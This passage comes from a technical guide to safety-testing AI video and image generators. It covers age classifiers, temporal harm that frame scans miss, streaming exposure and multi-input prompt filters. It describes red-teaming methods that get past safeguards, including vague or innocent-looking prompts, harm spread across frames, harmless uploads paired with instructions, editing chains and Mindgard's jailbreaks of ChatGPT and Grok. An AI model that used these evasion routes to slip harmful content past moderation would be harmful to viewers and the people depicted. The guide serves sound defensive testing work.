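| Fictitious adult | 965 | 7 | 958 | 99.27% |
| Fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 | 727 | 69.24% |

The classifier caught 1,555 of the 1,589 images that showed realistic children, a recall of 97.86%. It flagged 1,921 images in total, so its precision was 80.95%.

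OpenAI's card lists the classifier's accuracy as 99.28% for realistic adults and 97.37% for fictitious adults, but the counts show that the two figures are swapped. The classifier therefore wrongly flagged 2.6% of realistic adults, more than three times the rate implied by the printed figure.

The 34 misses are the most serious errors. About one in 47 pictures of realistic children passed as showing an adult. If a user had uploaded one of these pictures, Sora could have animated it, although OpenAI's other filters would still have checked the request and the clip.

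The classifier wrongly flagged 36 adults as minors, about one in 38. An adult flagged this way couldn't animate their own photograph. OpenAI acknowledged that age classifiers may underestimate the ages of people from some racial groups, who would then be refused more often. The published table doesn't break down the results by race, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

Fictitious children account for 323 of the 366 false alarms. Nearly a third of the permitted pictures of cartoon children would have been refused, which is a serious problem for animators. Distinguishing real from fictitious children is useful only for innocent scenes, because sexual images of fictitious children can also be illegal in both countries.

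The 80.95% would not have held in everyday use, because realistic children made up 32% of the test images and precision falls when they are rarer. Suppose users upload 10,000 realistic pictures of people, and 100 of them show children. At the error rates in the table, the classifier would flag about 98 of the children and 260 of the adults, so nearly three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. Recall doesn't depend on how common children are in the pictures, but it could fall if users' pictures were harder to judge than the test images.

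How much an error matters also depends on what the service does with a flagged picture. The first Sora refused to animate a picture that seemed to show a child. Sora 2 instead applied stricter filters to any video made from such a picture, so an adult misclassified as a teenager might have noticed nothing unless the video was violent or suggestive.

### Consent in tests with adults

The law on sexual images of adults depends largely on consent. In England and Wales, it can be a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The Act allows the future testing defence to cover these offences too. For now, a tester can't upload a photograph of a celebrity or colleague without their consent to check whether a model will produce such an image.

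The safest subjects are adults who have agreed in writing to the particular test. The agreement should cover what the clips may show, who will watch them, when the tester will delete them and how to withdraw. An actor who consented to a nude scene in a film has not consented to generated ones. Employees may find it hard to refuse their employer, so a developer should recruit volunteers from outside the company. Testers can also use invented adults, though a generated face may resemble a real person.

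Tests with volunteers show whether the service blocks sexual clips made from an uploaded face. They can't show whether the service can tell if the person consented, because the frames would look the same either way. They also don't cover famous people, whom a model may be able to depict without an upload; that case is part of testing for imitation.

Good records of these tests could also help a developer defend itself against prosecution. Since 29 June 2026 it has been an offence in England and Wales to make or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years. A developer has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the subject's consent.

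### Storing clips and protecting reviewers

Even lawful test clips can do harm if they leak. Testers should keep sexual and violent clips apart from their other files, give access only to named people, turn off automatic backups and syncing, and set a deletion date for each clip. Under the Act's rules on court orders to delete intimate images, which are not yet in force, a file counts as deleted only if no one can recover it. That is a good standard for testers too, and meeting it means also deleting thumbnails, backups and any copy held by the company that runs the automated judge. The tester can keep the scores, the date and the model version. But suspected child abuse material may be evidence, so testers should take legal advice before deleting it.

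Reviewing the clips is hard on people. The British government plans to set up an expert group to help prevent leaks and support researchers who could be emotionally affected by the work, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025). A reviewer can skim a chatbot's answer or stop at the first bad sentence, but may have to watch a whole video clip, with sound, to find out whether it breaks a rule. Having three people review each clip instead of one makes the verdict more reliable but triples the number of people exposed to it.

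Testers can reduce the strain on reviewers by letting them read a description of each clip first, then watch it at a small size, in greyscale and without sound. Reviewers may still have to listen to part of the audio, because some of the harmful content is in the sound. They should be volunteers who work in short sessions, can stop without giving a reason and have access to counselling.

A testing team can set up its upload matching so that a confirmed match goes straight into the reporting procedure and no one on the team has to open the file. The software British border officers use to scan phones works in a similar way, alerting them to known abuse material without showing them the images.

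## Testing for harm that appears only across frames

Temporal harm may not be visible in any single frame of a video, whereas a tester can usually point to the sentence that makes a chatbot's answer harmful.

### Static and dynamic risk

Output scans often examine frames one at a time, a method that developers carried over from image generators. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TrajShield*, express what such a scan looks for as a formula. For a clip V with frames v₁ to v_T, the static risk is

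R_stat(V) = max S_stat(v_t), over every frame t

S_stat is 1 if a frame breaks a rule by itself and 0 if it doesn't. Because the formula takes the maximum, one bad frame is enough to fail the clip. Dynamic risk depends on stretches of consecutive frames:

R_dyn(V) = max S_dyn(v_t₁, …, v_t₂), over every start t₁ and end t₂

S_dyn is 1 if the stretch from t₁ to t₂ breaks a rule when someone watches it in order. A clip is unsafe if either risk is 1. Dynamic risk takes far more work to check because a 15-second clip at 24 frames a second has 360 frames but 64,980 possible stretches. In practice, a person or a video model checks the whole clip for any part that breaks a rule.

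Zou and colleagues give the example of the request "two men in a heated argument in a parking lot", which breaks no rule. But the generator has to fill several seconds with movement that makes sense, and a natural continuation is for the men to shout, then shove each other, then fight, which is violence the user never requested.

This example combines two problems that call for different tests. The violence is missing from the prompt, so an input filter can't find it there, but a scan of single frames can catch the fight if it samples a frame such as one showing a punch landing. In T2VSafetyBench's example of an obscenity split across frames on a billboard, the user asked for the obscenity, but no frame contains all of it, so a scan of single frames can't catch it even if it checks every frame.

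### What a scan misses between samples

Scans usually skip most frames, so catching a brief harmful moment is partly luck. In 2024, OpenAI scanned Sora's output for child-safety violations at two frames a second and for deceptive election content at one frame a second.

Suppose something harmful stays on screen for d seconds, and the scan samples a frame every D seconds, starting at a random point. If d is at least as long as D, a sampled frame always lands on the event. If d is shorter, the probability is d/D. At two frames a second, D is 0.5 seconds, so the scan has a 40% chance of catching a 0.2-second event. At one frame a second, the chance falls to 20%. Catching the event every time would require five frames a second.

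Even when the classifier is given a frame that shows the event, it may not recognise the frame as harmful. If it recognises 90% of harmful frames, the 40% falls to 36%. Longer events give the classifier several attempts, but neighbouring frames look alike, so a classifier that misses one will often miss the next.

Some checks take a fixed number of frames from each clip, so they get weaker as clips get longer. *SANA-Streaming* (2026), a paper on real-time video editing, suggests sampling frames from the beginning, middle and end of a video. If a scan took only the first, middle and last frames of a 30-second clip, an event of almost 15 seconds could fall between two of them. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem in language models that process video, which can miss longer harmful segments as videos get longer.

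Miao and colleagues considered one frame a second enough for T2VSafetyBench because clips in 2024 changed only gradually from one frame to the next. Even then, sampling at that rate may have missed some harm. On the temporal prompts, volunteers who watched the generator Pika's three-second clips in full judged 91% of them unsafe, while the automated judge, which saw about three frames of each clip, judged 81% unsafe. Generators can now produce fast action and 30-second clips, so testers shouldn't assume that one frame a second is enough.

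A developer can test its own scan directly by setting it to flag a harmless test card, inserting the card into ordinary clips for 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 seconds, and measuring the fraction of insertions the scan reports. If that fraction differs much from d/D, the scan isn't sampling at the rate the developer expects.

### Why denser sampling isn't enough

Checking every frame would remove the luck, but it would still miss some harm, as Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*. If a check scores every frame and blocks a clip when the highest score passes a threshold, shuffling the frames doesn't change the verdict, because the highest score stays the same. So if a harmful clip becomes harmless when shuffled, and the check rightly allows the shuffled version, it must also allow the original. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because both versions would still get the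 same verdict.

To find out whether such clips exist in practice, they generated videos with an open model, LTX-Video, using prompts from two of T2VSafetyBench's temporal aspects. They then ran an image classifier on eight of each clip's 97 frames. Across several wordings of the prompts, 107 clips passed this check even though a video model that processed the frames in order classified them as harmful. When they ran the image classifier on all 97 frames, it caught 35 of the 107 clips, about a third, and still passed the other 72.

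A better image classifier didn't solve the rest of the problem. On a separate set of 29 clips in which every frame had passed, a general vision-language model looking at one frame at a time flagged only 24%.

Cao and colleagues also asked 110 people to rate 61 of the harmful clips and 64 harmless ones. Each person saw the clips in only one form, because anyone who had watched a clip in order would recognise it when it was shuffled. A harm rating above 50 out of 100 counted as a decision to block.

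| What people saw | Blocked, harmful clips | Blocked, harmless clips |
|---|---|---|
| Video in order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight stills in order | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Reversed video | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| One frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

Shuffling makes a video jerky and hard to follow, which might lower the ratings for reasons unrelated to harm. The result for reversed video is the most informative because the video still moves smoothly, yet the block rate fell even further than with shuffling. For the clips that passed on every frame, people blocked 5.4% of single frames, about the same as for harmless clips.

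Eight stills in order preserved most of the effect, so an automated judge may not need every frame. It does need to see the frames in order and be asked about the whole sequence.

Testers also can't assume that a video classifier is sensitive to frame order. When Cao and colleagues shuffled 168 real action clips, the average score from X-CLIP, a model that matches videos to text, only changed from 0.2429 to 0.2430. The video model they used as a judge did better. Given a harmful clip and a shuffled one, it would score the harmful clip higher about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 84% for people's ratings. But it also labeled 54% of the shuffled clips harmful, while a majority of viewers did so for only 11%, so on its own it would block many harmless videos.

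The proof holds for any check that ignores frame order, but the counts depend on the set-up. Cao and colleagues used open models and rebuilt a typical filter, because no company lets outsiders inspect its own. They set the blocking threshold from only 30 harmless clips, and a different 30 could have changed it substantially. The problem was also concentrated in sequential-action clips. With the benchmark's own wording, 26 of 208 of these clips were harmful but passed the eight-frame check, compared with none of the 284 coherent-context clips.

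### TrajShield: predicting the clip from the prompt

Zou and colleagues tried to prevent these clips with TrajShield, a defence that predicts how the scene will develop and rewrites the prompt before the generator runs.

Its language model first separates the prompt into the setting, the user's purpose and the action, and writes out the action as a beginning, a midpoint and an end. If the user describes only an argument, the model fills in how the argument would probably continue.

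TrajShield then gives each of these three moments three risk scores. Content risk measures whether the moment is harmful by itself. Transition risk measures whether the change from the previous moment is an escalation, even if both moments are acceptable. Prospective risk measures where the scene is heading. TrajShield takes the highest score for each moment and finds the earliest moment at which that score passes a threshold.

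Finally, it rewrites the action from that point on and leaves the setting and everything earlier unchanged. For example, a fight might become a tense verbal standoff. If no point passes the threshold, the generator receives the original prompt.

The main test used 700 plainly worded unsafe prompts, 50 for each of T2VSafetyBench's 14 aspects, on six commercial systems. An automated judge scored the clips, and for three of the systems, a majority vote of three people also determined the labels. The overall attack success rates from the two methods were within two percentage points of each other. This table shows the automated judge's rates, with averages for the temporal and other aspects calculated from the published results.

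| System | Temporal aspects, no defence | Other aspects, no defence | All aspects, no defence | All aspects, TrajShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixverse 5.5 | 71% | 70% | 70% | 16% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 67% | 69% | 69% | 18% |
| Kling 2.1 | 30% | 57% | 51% | 18% |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 67% | 71% | 70% | 18% |
| Veo 3.1 | 69% | 71% | 70% | 16% |
| Sora 2 | 96% | 89% | 91% | 21% |

Anyone quoting the paper should use its tables, because its prose assigns Sora's 90.71% to Kling, which in fact had the lowest undefended average.

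Without a defence, attacks succeeded about 67% of the time on the three temporal aspects and 71% on the other eleven, so the temporal aspects weren't easier to trigger. The difference comes entirely from Kling, and both averages are 74% when it is excluded. Kling may have blocked the temporal sequences or failed to generate them. With the TrajShield defence, average attack success fell to 14% on the temporal aspects and 19% on the rest.

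Zou and colleagues also compared it with three simpler defences on three of the systems.

| Defence | Pixverse | Veo | Sora |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 91% |
| Keyword blacklist | 62% | 59% | 82% |
| Text classifier | 46% | 35% | 68% |
| Generic rewriting by a language model | 31% | 42% | 52% |
| TrajShield | 16% | 16% | 21% |

The blacklist did little even though the prompts were openly unsafe. Generic rewriting is the fairest comparison because, like TrajShield, it uses a language model to change the prompt. On all three systems, at most half as many attacks succeeded with TrajShield as with generic rewriting. Of 50 prompts based on real unsafe videos, between 20% and 48% succeeded without a defence, and at most about 6% succeeded with TrajShield.

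In Zou and colleagues' component tests on Kling, attacks succeeded on 64% of the sequential-action prompts when the defence ran without its final rewriting stage, compared with 28% when there was no defence at all. The remaining stages may have spelled out action that the original prompts left vague, making it easier for Kling to draw. Developers who add a prompt rewriter should also test the system without it, in case the rewriter adds harm.

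The quality test was less demanding than the safety test. Zou and colleagues ran 300 prompts about everyday activities and found that the clips matched the prompts about as well as they did without TrajShield. None of those prompts raised safety concerns, so the test can't show how TrajShield affects a film-maker who has a legitimate reason to want the fight. TrajShield might turn the fight into a standoff without blocking anything, and the change wouldn't appear in a log of refusals. Its three-step prediction is also coarse, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge, and may not suit long or complicated scenes.

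The biggest gap concerns the parking-lot argument. The 700 prompts openly request harmful content, so the results don't measure how often innocent requests escalate. Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*. They ran 130 harmless requests on risky subjects through a small open model, and their automated judges found harm in 23.8% of the clips. For ordinary control requests, the rate was 2.7%, which they treat as the judges' false-alarm rate.

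A commercial system with a full safety stack should do better than a bare open model, but escalation is common enough to test for. Most of the unrequested harm was visible in a single frame. On a wider set of 509 requests that never named the harm, an image check at two frames per second cut the average number of harmful frames a viewer saw from 7.9 to 2.1. Frame scans are therefore useful against scenes that escalate by accident, but much less useful against harm that depends on the order of frames.

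Automated tests can also target temporal weaknesses. *TEAR* (He, Hou and colleagues, CVPR 2026) reports attack success above 80% across open and commercial systems, compared with 57% for the best earlier method.

### When viewers see the clip before the final check

All these checks assume that the service can withhold a clip until checking is finished. A streaming generator shows each part as soon as it is ready, so viewers may see the harm before a check finds it, and half a second of video can be enough to show a shocking image. Chatbots that display their answers as they write have the same problem, but a reader usually learns little from part of a sentence of instructions.

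Runway's September 2026 account of its system for real-time video describes three checks. A fast filter screens the user's input. While the stream plays, the system sends frames to a classifier and stops the stream if it finds a violation. A final check covers the whole video before the user can download or share it, because a frame may seem fine but be "problematic in the context of the full video", as McDowell writes. This last check can stop a harmful sequence from spreading, but it can't prevent the first viewer from seeing it.

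Testers therefore have to measure both whether the system catches harmful material and how long the viewer sees it. If the system samples a frame every D seconds and needs r seconds to review it, a continuous harmful scene can stay on screen for up to D + r seconds, and for D/2 + r seconds on average. Runway puts its average review time at under half a second but doesn't say how often it samples. At one frame a second with a half-second review, a viewer would see about one second of the scene on average and 1.5 seconds at worst. An event that lasts 0.2 seconds would be over before the system could stop the stream. Slower-than-average reviews would lengthen the exposure, so testers should report the longest exposures along with the average.

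Cao, Ding and colleagues measured exposure as the number of harmful frames that reach the viewer before the system stops the stream. They used a generator that releases video in chunks of about 12 frames, for a total of 81 frames, or five seconds. These are their averages for unsafe prompts:

| Defence | Harmful frames shown |
|---|---|
| None | 46.25 |
| Image check, 1 frame a second | 14.20 |
| Image check, 2 frames a second | 12.10 |
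| Image check, 16 frames a second | 9.36 |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 |

Checking all 16 frames per second instead of one reduced exposure by only a third. Replacing the image check with a model that processes each chunk as a short video reduced it by more than nine-tenths. The video model was also faster, taking 1.85 seconds per stream against 4.55 for the image check on all 16 frames. Sequential action was the hardest category for the detectors. This is consistent with how such harm develops. If each movement is harmless until the last one completes the sequence, there is nothing to stop until the viewer has seen nearly all of it.

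The comparison is partly circular because the video model that did so well also helped decide which frames were harmful. To check this, Cao, Ding and colleagues had people label 70 complete streams. The video model kept its advantage under those labels, letting through 1.2 frames after the harm began, compared with 48.6 for the undefended generator.

To save computing power, they also built a lightweight guard that reads the generator's internal state and calls the video model only for suspicious chunks. It let through 2.35 harmful frames on average while examining about one-fifteenth as much harmless video. The same amount of checking on randomly chosen chunks let through 37.20 harmful frames. Unlike Runway's system, the guard holds back a suspicious chunk until the video model has checked it, which added about 0.14 seconds of delay to a typical stream.

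The guard did worse when the user's request changed partway through a stream. It left 6.63 harmful frames on average, compared with 1.48 when the video model ran on every chunk. The guard reacted late because the generator's internal state still partly reflected the harmless opening. Testers of interactive products should therefore include sessions that start harmlessly and later turn harmful. A service that screens only the opening request would never check the new one.

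### A test procedure

Testers need both prompts that openly request harmful sequences and ordinary prompts about tense situations, such as arguments, car chases and crowded protests. Each harmful prompt should have a harmless version, such as an argument that ends in an apology. If the safety stack also blocks the harmless version, it is probably reacting to the subject rather than to what happens.

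If ordinary prompts escalate 23.8% of the time, as they did with the small open model, a tester who generates 11 clips would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If the rate is 1%, the tester would need about 300 clips for the same chance. Three-second clips would cost less, but they may end before the argument turns violent.

**Whole-clip review.** Reviewers should watch each clip in full at normal speed, with sound, before anyone looks at stills. They should note when the harm starts and ends, because the sampling formula uses its duration as d. Only clips that fail need the more detailed checks below.

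For each failed clip, a reviewer describes the situation before and after the harm and says what changed. This applies TrajShield's idea of transition risk to the finished video rather than to a prediction. Other reviewers, who haven't seen the clip, then judge its frames one at a time. If they find nothing wrong with any frame, the harm probably lies in the sequence. The tester should also give the automated judge shuffled and reversed copies of the clips. If its scores barely change on clips whose harm depends on order, it isn't using the order, and its passes on other clips are weak evidence that they are free of this kind of harm.

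Harm can come from the combination of sound and picture. A crowd running down a street could be the start of a marathon, but with gunshots on the soundtrack it looks like an attack. Reviewers should therefore judge the muted picture, the sound alone and the two together, again with different people for each version.

Automated judges are a weak substitute for human reviewers at this step. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested generators that make video with sound, using 11,024 requests that combined text, images, audio and video. Three automated judges were unanimous on only 62% of the results and missed cases in which picture and sound were harmful together. Three experts then labelled all 32,592 clips and were unanimous on 96%.

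The inputs also need to be assessed together. In 1,450 of the requests, every input was harmless by itself but the combination was harmful. Harmless inputs could also make an openly harmful one harder for the filters to detect. As Jiang and colleagues added harmless inputs around the same harmful one, recall fell from 79% to 60% for one model and from 73% to 56% for another.

**Longer and extended clips.** The tester should run some prompts at the product's maximum length, then use every tool that continues or joins clips. In the streaming tests by Cao, Ding and colleagues, tripling the length of an undefended stream raised the average number of harmful frames from 46 to 134. OpenAI's outside testers tried Sora's storyboard, recut, remix and blend tools in 2024 and found that a series of steps could produce violations that a single prompt couldn't. If a service scans only the newly generated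 part of an extended clip, it can miss a harmful sequence that begins in the old part and ends in the new one. Reviewers should watch the whole joined video, even if both parts have already passed.

The pattern of results then shows the developer which safeguard to fix:

| What reviewers find | Likely weakness |
|---|---|
| A frame that the scan examined is harmful by itself | The image classifier |
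| A harmful frame falls between samples | The sampling rate |
| Every frame is harmless, but the ordered clip is harmful | No effective check of the sequence |
| Picture and sound are harmful only together | No effective joint check |
| Two parts are harmless until the user joins them | No check of the joined clip |

Outside testers can fill in most of this table themselves, but to distinguish a weak classifier from sparse sampling, they need the developer to tell them which frames the scan examined.

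## Testing prompt filters when the harm is in the picture, not the words

A chatbot's input and output filters both read text, so a developer can apply nearly the same test to each. A video generator's rules cover what viewers will see and hear, but when a user types a request, the input filter has to predict the video from the words alone.

A filter that checks only a prompt's words can block harmless requests and miss harmful ones. "The director shot the actress at dawn" probably describes a film crew at work, but a filter that looks for violent words may block it. A prompt can also describe a famous cartoon character by its colours and clothes without naming it, or describe how a forbidden scene looks without using any term in the rules. A vague prompt may contain nothing to block, because the model supplies the content, as in Google's "civil conflict" example.

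### What Sora's testers found in 2024

OpenAI found gaps of this kind in the first Sora. Outside testers in nine countries tested more than 15,000 generations between September and December 2024, while the company was still changing the safeguards. Prompts with medical, science fiction or fantasy settings weakened the protections against sexual content until OpenAI added new ones. The company doesn't explain why, but one likely reason is that filters have to tolerate more in those settings, since a medical film may need to show a bare chest.

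Testers could also turn an uploaded picture or video that broke no rule into a sexual or violent clip or a deepfake. A filter that checked only the upload would have correctly accepted it, and one that checked only a short editing instruction might also have found nothing wrong.

OpenAI responded by adjusting its prompt filters, blocklists and classifier thresholds, and it applied stricter moderation to uploads that showed people. Sora's stack also included a customised version of GPT that received the prompt, any upload and the output together, so it could catch harmful combinations. Video generation is slow enough that extra checks can run during it without making the user wait longer, whereas a chatbot that starts answering at once has less time for them.

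OpenAI didn't publish how many of the 15,000 generations broke the rules, so they don't provide a failure rate. In the separate nudity evaluation of roughly 200 samples, the input checks alone stopped 97.25%, and the input and output checks together stopped 97.59%, a difference of about one sample. These totals don't show whether the output scan was weak or whether most of the samples that passed the input checks led to harmless clips that the scan rightly allowed.

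### A picture and a prompt that are harmful together

Google gives the example of the caption "image of a pig", which is harmless on its own but harmful when paired with a video of a person from a marginalised group. Users can create the same problem by uploading a picture and typing a request. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pictures of two presidential candidates with an instruction to make them hug. Neither the pictures nor the instruction breaks a rule, but the resulting video shows something that never happened.

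Their benchmark has 392 pairs of a starting frame and a text prompt, in ten categories that include self-harm, misinformation and animal cruelty. The researchers searched image and video collections for frames, ideally ones that were harmless by themselves. Some categories needed pictures of people interacting, so they also cut people out of separate pictures and placed them on one background. For each frame, GPT-4 wrote a prompt meant to lead to a violation, and the researchers reviewed the pairs by hand.

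They ran the pairs on three open models and two commercial ones. GPT-4o rated how unsafe each clip was, and another model rated how well the clip matched the prompt.

| Model | Type | Unsafety (lower is safer) | Quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX | Open | 44.5 | 66.8 |
| Open-Sora-Plan 1.2 | Open | 33.6 | 63.2 |
| I2VGen-XL | Open | 31.0 | 50.1 |
| Kling 1.0 | Commercial | 24.7 | 59.8 |
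| Runway Gen-3 Turbo | Commercial | 17.1 | 46.9 |

These are average ratings, so 44.5 doesn't mean that 44.5% of the clips were harmful. The paper says Gen-3 Turbo scored 27.4% lower than CogVideoX, but the gap is 27.4 points, or about 62%.

All five models are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to current products. Ma, Liu and colleagues credit the commercial models' better results to their guardrails, which blocked some of the pairs, and that is probably part of the explanation. But Gen-3 Turbo also had the lowest quality score and struggled with an ordinary request for a woman to dance, so some of its clips may have been safe only because it failed to follow the prompt.

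The more lasting result is that filters that check only one input often fail. Ma, Liu and colleagues tested one guardrail that checked only the prompts and another that checked only the starting frames. These guardrails failed about 80% of the time in seven of the ten categories. The text guardrail stopped 35% of the self-harm prompts and none of the misinformation prompts, perhaps because some of the self-harm prompts included an explicit request for the harmful act. When a prompt's wording is truly harmless, a text filter would probably do worse than the benchmark's overall results suggest.

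Newer generators have the same problem. Jiang and colleagues sent their 11,024 harmful multi-input requests to ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. Of these, 3,804 returned no video, 3,750 produced the intended harm and 3,470 produced a video without it. When every input was harmless by itself, the share that produced the intended harm was 24% with two inputs and 74% with four, though only 50 requests had four.

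Two guards that could read only text caught 36% and 32% of the requests, partly because 39% of the requests contained no text. Among requests with text, the better guard still caught only about 58%. Two models that received every input caught 61% and 72% of all requests.

In *ConceptGuard*, Ma, Cai and colleagues (2025) compared defences by running 100 unsafe requests, each with a prompt and an image, on CogVideoX. With no defence, an automated judge found harm in 90 of the clips. A method that suppresses unsafe meanings in the prompt alone reduced this to 80, but all 25 sexual requests still produced harmful clips. ConceptGuard, which checks the prompt and image together and then alters both, reduced the total to 10. Altering only the image left 62 harmful clips.

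This comparison favours ConceptGuard, because its detector had trained on other examples from the same dataset. However, the detector also classified 96% of inputs correctly on a second set it hadn't trained on.

### A vague prompt that produced violent pictures

In June 2026, Mindgard, a British company that sells red teaming, showed the BBC that a simple prompt could make ChatGPT generate sexualised and violent images. According to the BBC's report, republished by MyJoyOnline, Mindgard had slightly altered a prompt that people were sharing for comic results. The new version didn't specify a subject, but the images included a dead young woman covered in blood and another tied up and gagged. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, called the prompt "perfectly innocent-looking".

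A filter that checks the words of a prompt finds little to flag here, so protection has to come mainly from the model's own limits on what it generates and the check on the finished image. OpenAI said it had added safeguards against this type of prompt and had several layers of protection. Mindgard replied that small further changes still produced such images. It had first reported the problem to OpenAI in May and received only an automated response.

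Mindgard benefits from publicity about such failures, and the report doesn't include the number of attempts Mindgard made. The failure was real, because the BBC saw some of the images and OpenAI changed its safeguards, but nobody outside the two companies knows how common it was.

The number of attempts became an issue a month later, when Mindgard made a similar finding about Grok. Grok repeatedly refused the prompt in the tests for Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), but Mindgard said that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. Both accounts could be accurate, because a prompt that works one time in 50 would fail ten times in a row about 82% of the time.

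### Logging every layer

For each attempt, including failed ones, a tester should log the original prompt and any uploads, the rewritten prompt, the input filter's decision, the clip and the output scan's decision. Developers can see all of this, while outsiders can usually see only some of it. Developers can also let a request continue after one layer has rejected it, to find out what the other layers would have done, unless the clip itself would be illegal.

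*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on an open image generator, describes how its prompt rewriter turns implicit descriptions into explicit instructions that the model can draw. This can help a filter, because harm that the user only implied may be explicit in the rewritten prompt, but only if the filter runs after the rewriter. Testers can find out how much this matters by running the filter on both the original and rewritten versions of each prompt.

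Testers should try the same harms through every route, including uploads and editing tools. They should also pair each unsafe prompt with a permitted one that is as similar as possible. For example, SafeGen-Bench has a starting frame of hands next to a knife, and the self-harm prompt for that frame could be paired with "chop vegetables." Testers who need a large set can start from *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark for image generators with 4,600 permitted prompts and 1,785 unsafe ones.

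If a test includes only harmful prompts, a filter that blocks too much can look like the best one. Jiang and colleagues built 550 permitted requests by removing the harmful inputs from harmful requests. The filter that had caught 72% of the harmful requests wrongly flagged 24% of the permitted ones, while the one that had caught 61% wrongly flagged only 10%. Their own filter, PerceptGuard, did better on both counts, catching 86% and wrongly flagging 9%.

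The safe and unsafe prompts in a pair should have the same kinds of attachment. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found that attaching a blank image made chat models refuse permitted prompts on sensitive subjects more often, but not neutral prompts. If only the unsafe prompts came with pictures, a tester might conclude that the filter had detected harm when it was reacting to the attachment.

Suppose that a tester runs 100 unsafe prompts and their 100 permitted partners through each of three routes. These figures are invented:

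| Result | Text | Upload and text | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompt, blocked at input | 70 | 30 | 25 |
| Unsafe prompt, harmless clip delivered | 14 | 20 | 15 |
| Unsafe prompt, harmful clip caught by output scan | 12 | 40 | 20 |
| Unsafe prompt, harmful clip delivered | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Permitted prompt, blocked at input | 22 | 5 | 4 |
| Permitted prompt, blocked by output scan | 3 | 15 | 2 |
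| Permitted prompt, clip delivered | 75 | 80 | 94 |

The overall attack success rate is 18%, but it ranges from 4% for text to 40% for editing. The input filter is weak on both uploads and editing. The output scan makes up for much of this on uploads, where it catches 40 of the 50 harmful clips, but on editing it catches only 20 of 60. The developer should therefore start with the output scan on the editing route, perhaps by checking whether it covers the whole clip or only the part that changed.

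The service refused 25 permitted prompts on the text route. The input filter caused 22 of those refusals, so it is probably reacting to alarming words. On the upload route, the service refused 20 permitted prompts. The output scan caused 15 of those refusals, and relaxing the text filter would not prevent those 15.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives a real count of this kind for an image generator. The company ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images and recorded which layers would have caught each violating result. It did the same, with repeated runs, for a "thinking" mode that can turn an unsafe request into a safe one before generating an image. The overlaps in this table are calculated from the published totals.

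| Which check caught the violating image | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Both the prompt check and the image check | 469 (68.5%) | 173 (37.3%) |
| Image check only | 129 (18.8%) | 184 (39.7%) |
| Prompt check only | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Neither | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| All violating images | 685 of 3,112 | 464 of 6,944 |

In standard mode, the prompt check missed 156 of the 685 violating images, or 23%, and the image check caught 129 of those 156. This is a very direct measure of how often checking the prompt misses harm in the picture, though it covers only still images and deliberately difficult prompts. The two checks also tended to miss the same images. If their errors had been unrelated, about 20 images would have passed both checks, but 27 did.

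Thinking mode reduced the share of images that broke the rules from 22% to 6.7%. But the checks caught a smaller share of the remaining violations, probably because the model had already made the obvious requests safe. Violations that passed both checks made up almost the same share of all images in each mode, 0.87% in standard and 0.84% in thinking. A developer that improves one layer therefore has to measure the others again. Another model graded the images, so the table leaves out any violations the grader missed.

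Testers should also separate results by type of harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) gives results for hostile prompts by category. With one of the product's two models, only 10.4% of the sexual prompts led to a safe image, and the stack blocked 89.1%. For hate, 87.7% led to a safe image and the stack blocked 11.9%. Few unsafe images got through in either category, but protection against sexual images depends far more on the stack. If a software update broke the filters, users would see the biggest change in sexual images.

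### Comparing the remedies

Blocklists are fast, predictable and cheap to run, and they work well for fixed names and terms. They can't interpret descriptions or analyze images, so they make sense only as a first layer.

A text classifier handles unfamiliar wording better but still can't analyze uploaded images. The results from ConceptGuard and Seedance 2.0 support checking all the inputs together, and OpenAI lists combined analysis of prompts and input images among its safeguards for ChatGPT Images 2.5. The main drawback is false alarms. OpenAI's filter for deceptive election content in the first Sora had a recall of 98.23% on about 500 synthetic prompts, but roughly one in nine of its flags was wrong.

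Rewriting a prompt can let a system fulfil a request that a filter would refuse. Sora's rewriter described branded objects in generic terms and removed the names of public figures, although a description can still identify a person. A rewritten prompt can also still lead to an unsafe picture. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) describes a method that checks the image and, if it fails, generates another with an instruction to use a safer style. Rewriting the text does not change an uploaded picture. A log of refusals won't show a rewriter's changes, so testers should compare the clips from permitted prompts with the user's original request.

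Output scans have the advantage of examining the content the rules cover, but they still make mistakes, even on content as familiar as nudity. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) generated 36,000 images that should have been blocked, varying the harmless parts of each scene. Classifiers, including GPT-4o and Gemini, missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual content. A classifier might catch a nude figure in an empty scene but miss one in a crowd. The images were meant to expose such errors, so the everyday miss rate may be lower, but the researchers also found similar failures in Sora and Veo 3.

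Developers can test their own scans in a similar way, by keeping the forbidden element fixed and changing the background, lighting or number of people. If recall falls sharply, the classifier relies too much on the surroundings. Developers should also make the same changes to permitted scenes, to check that a fix doesn't make the scan block ones such as crowded beaches.

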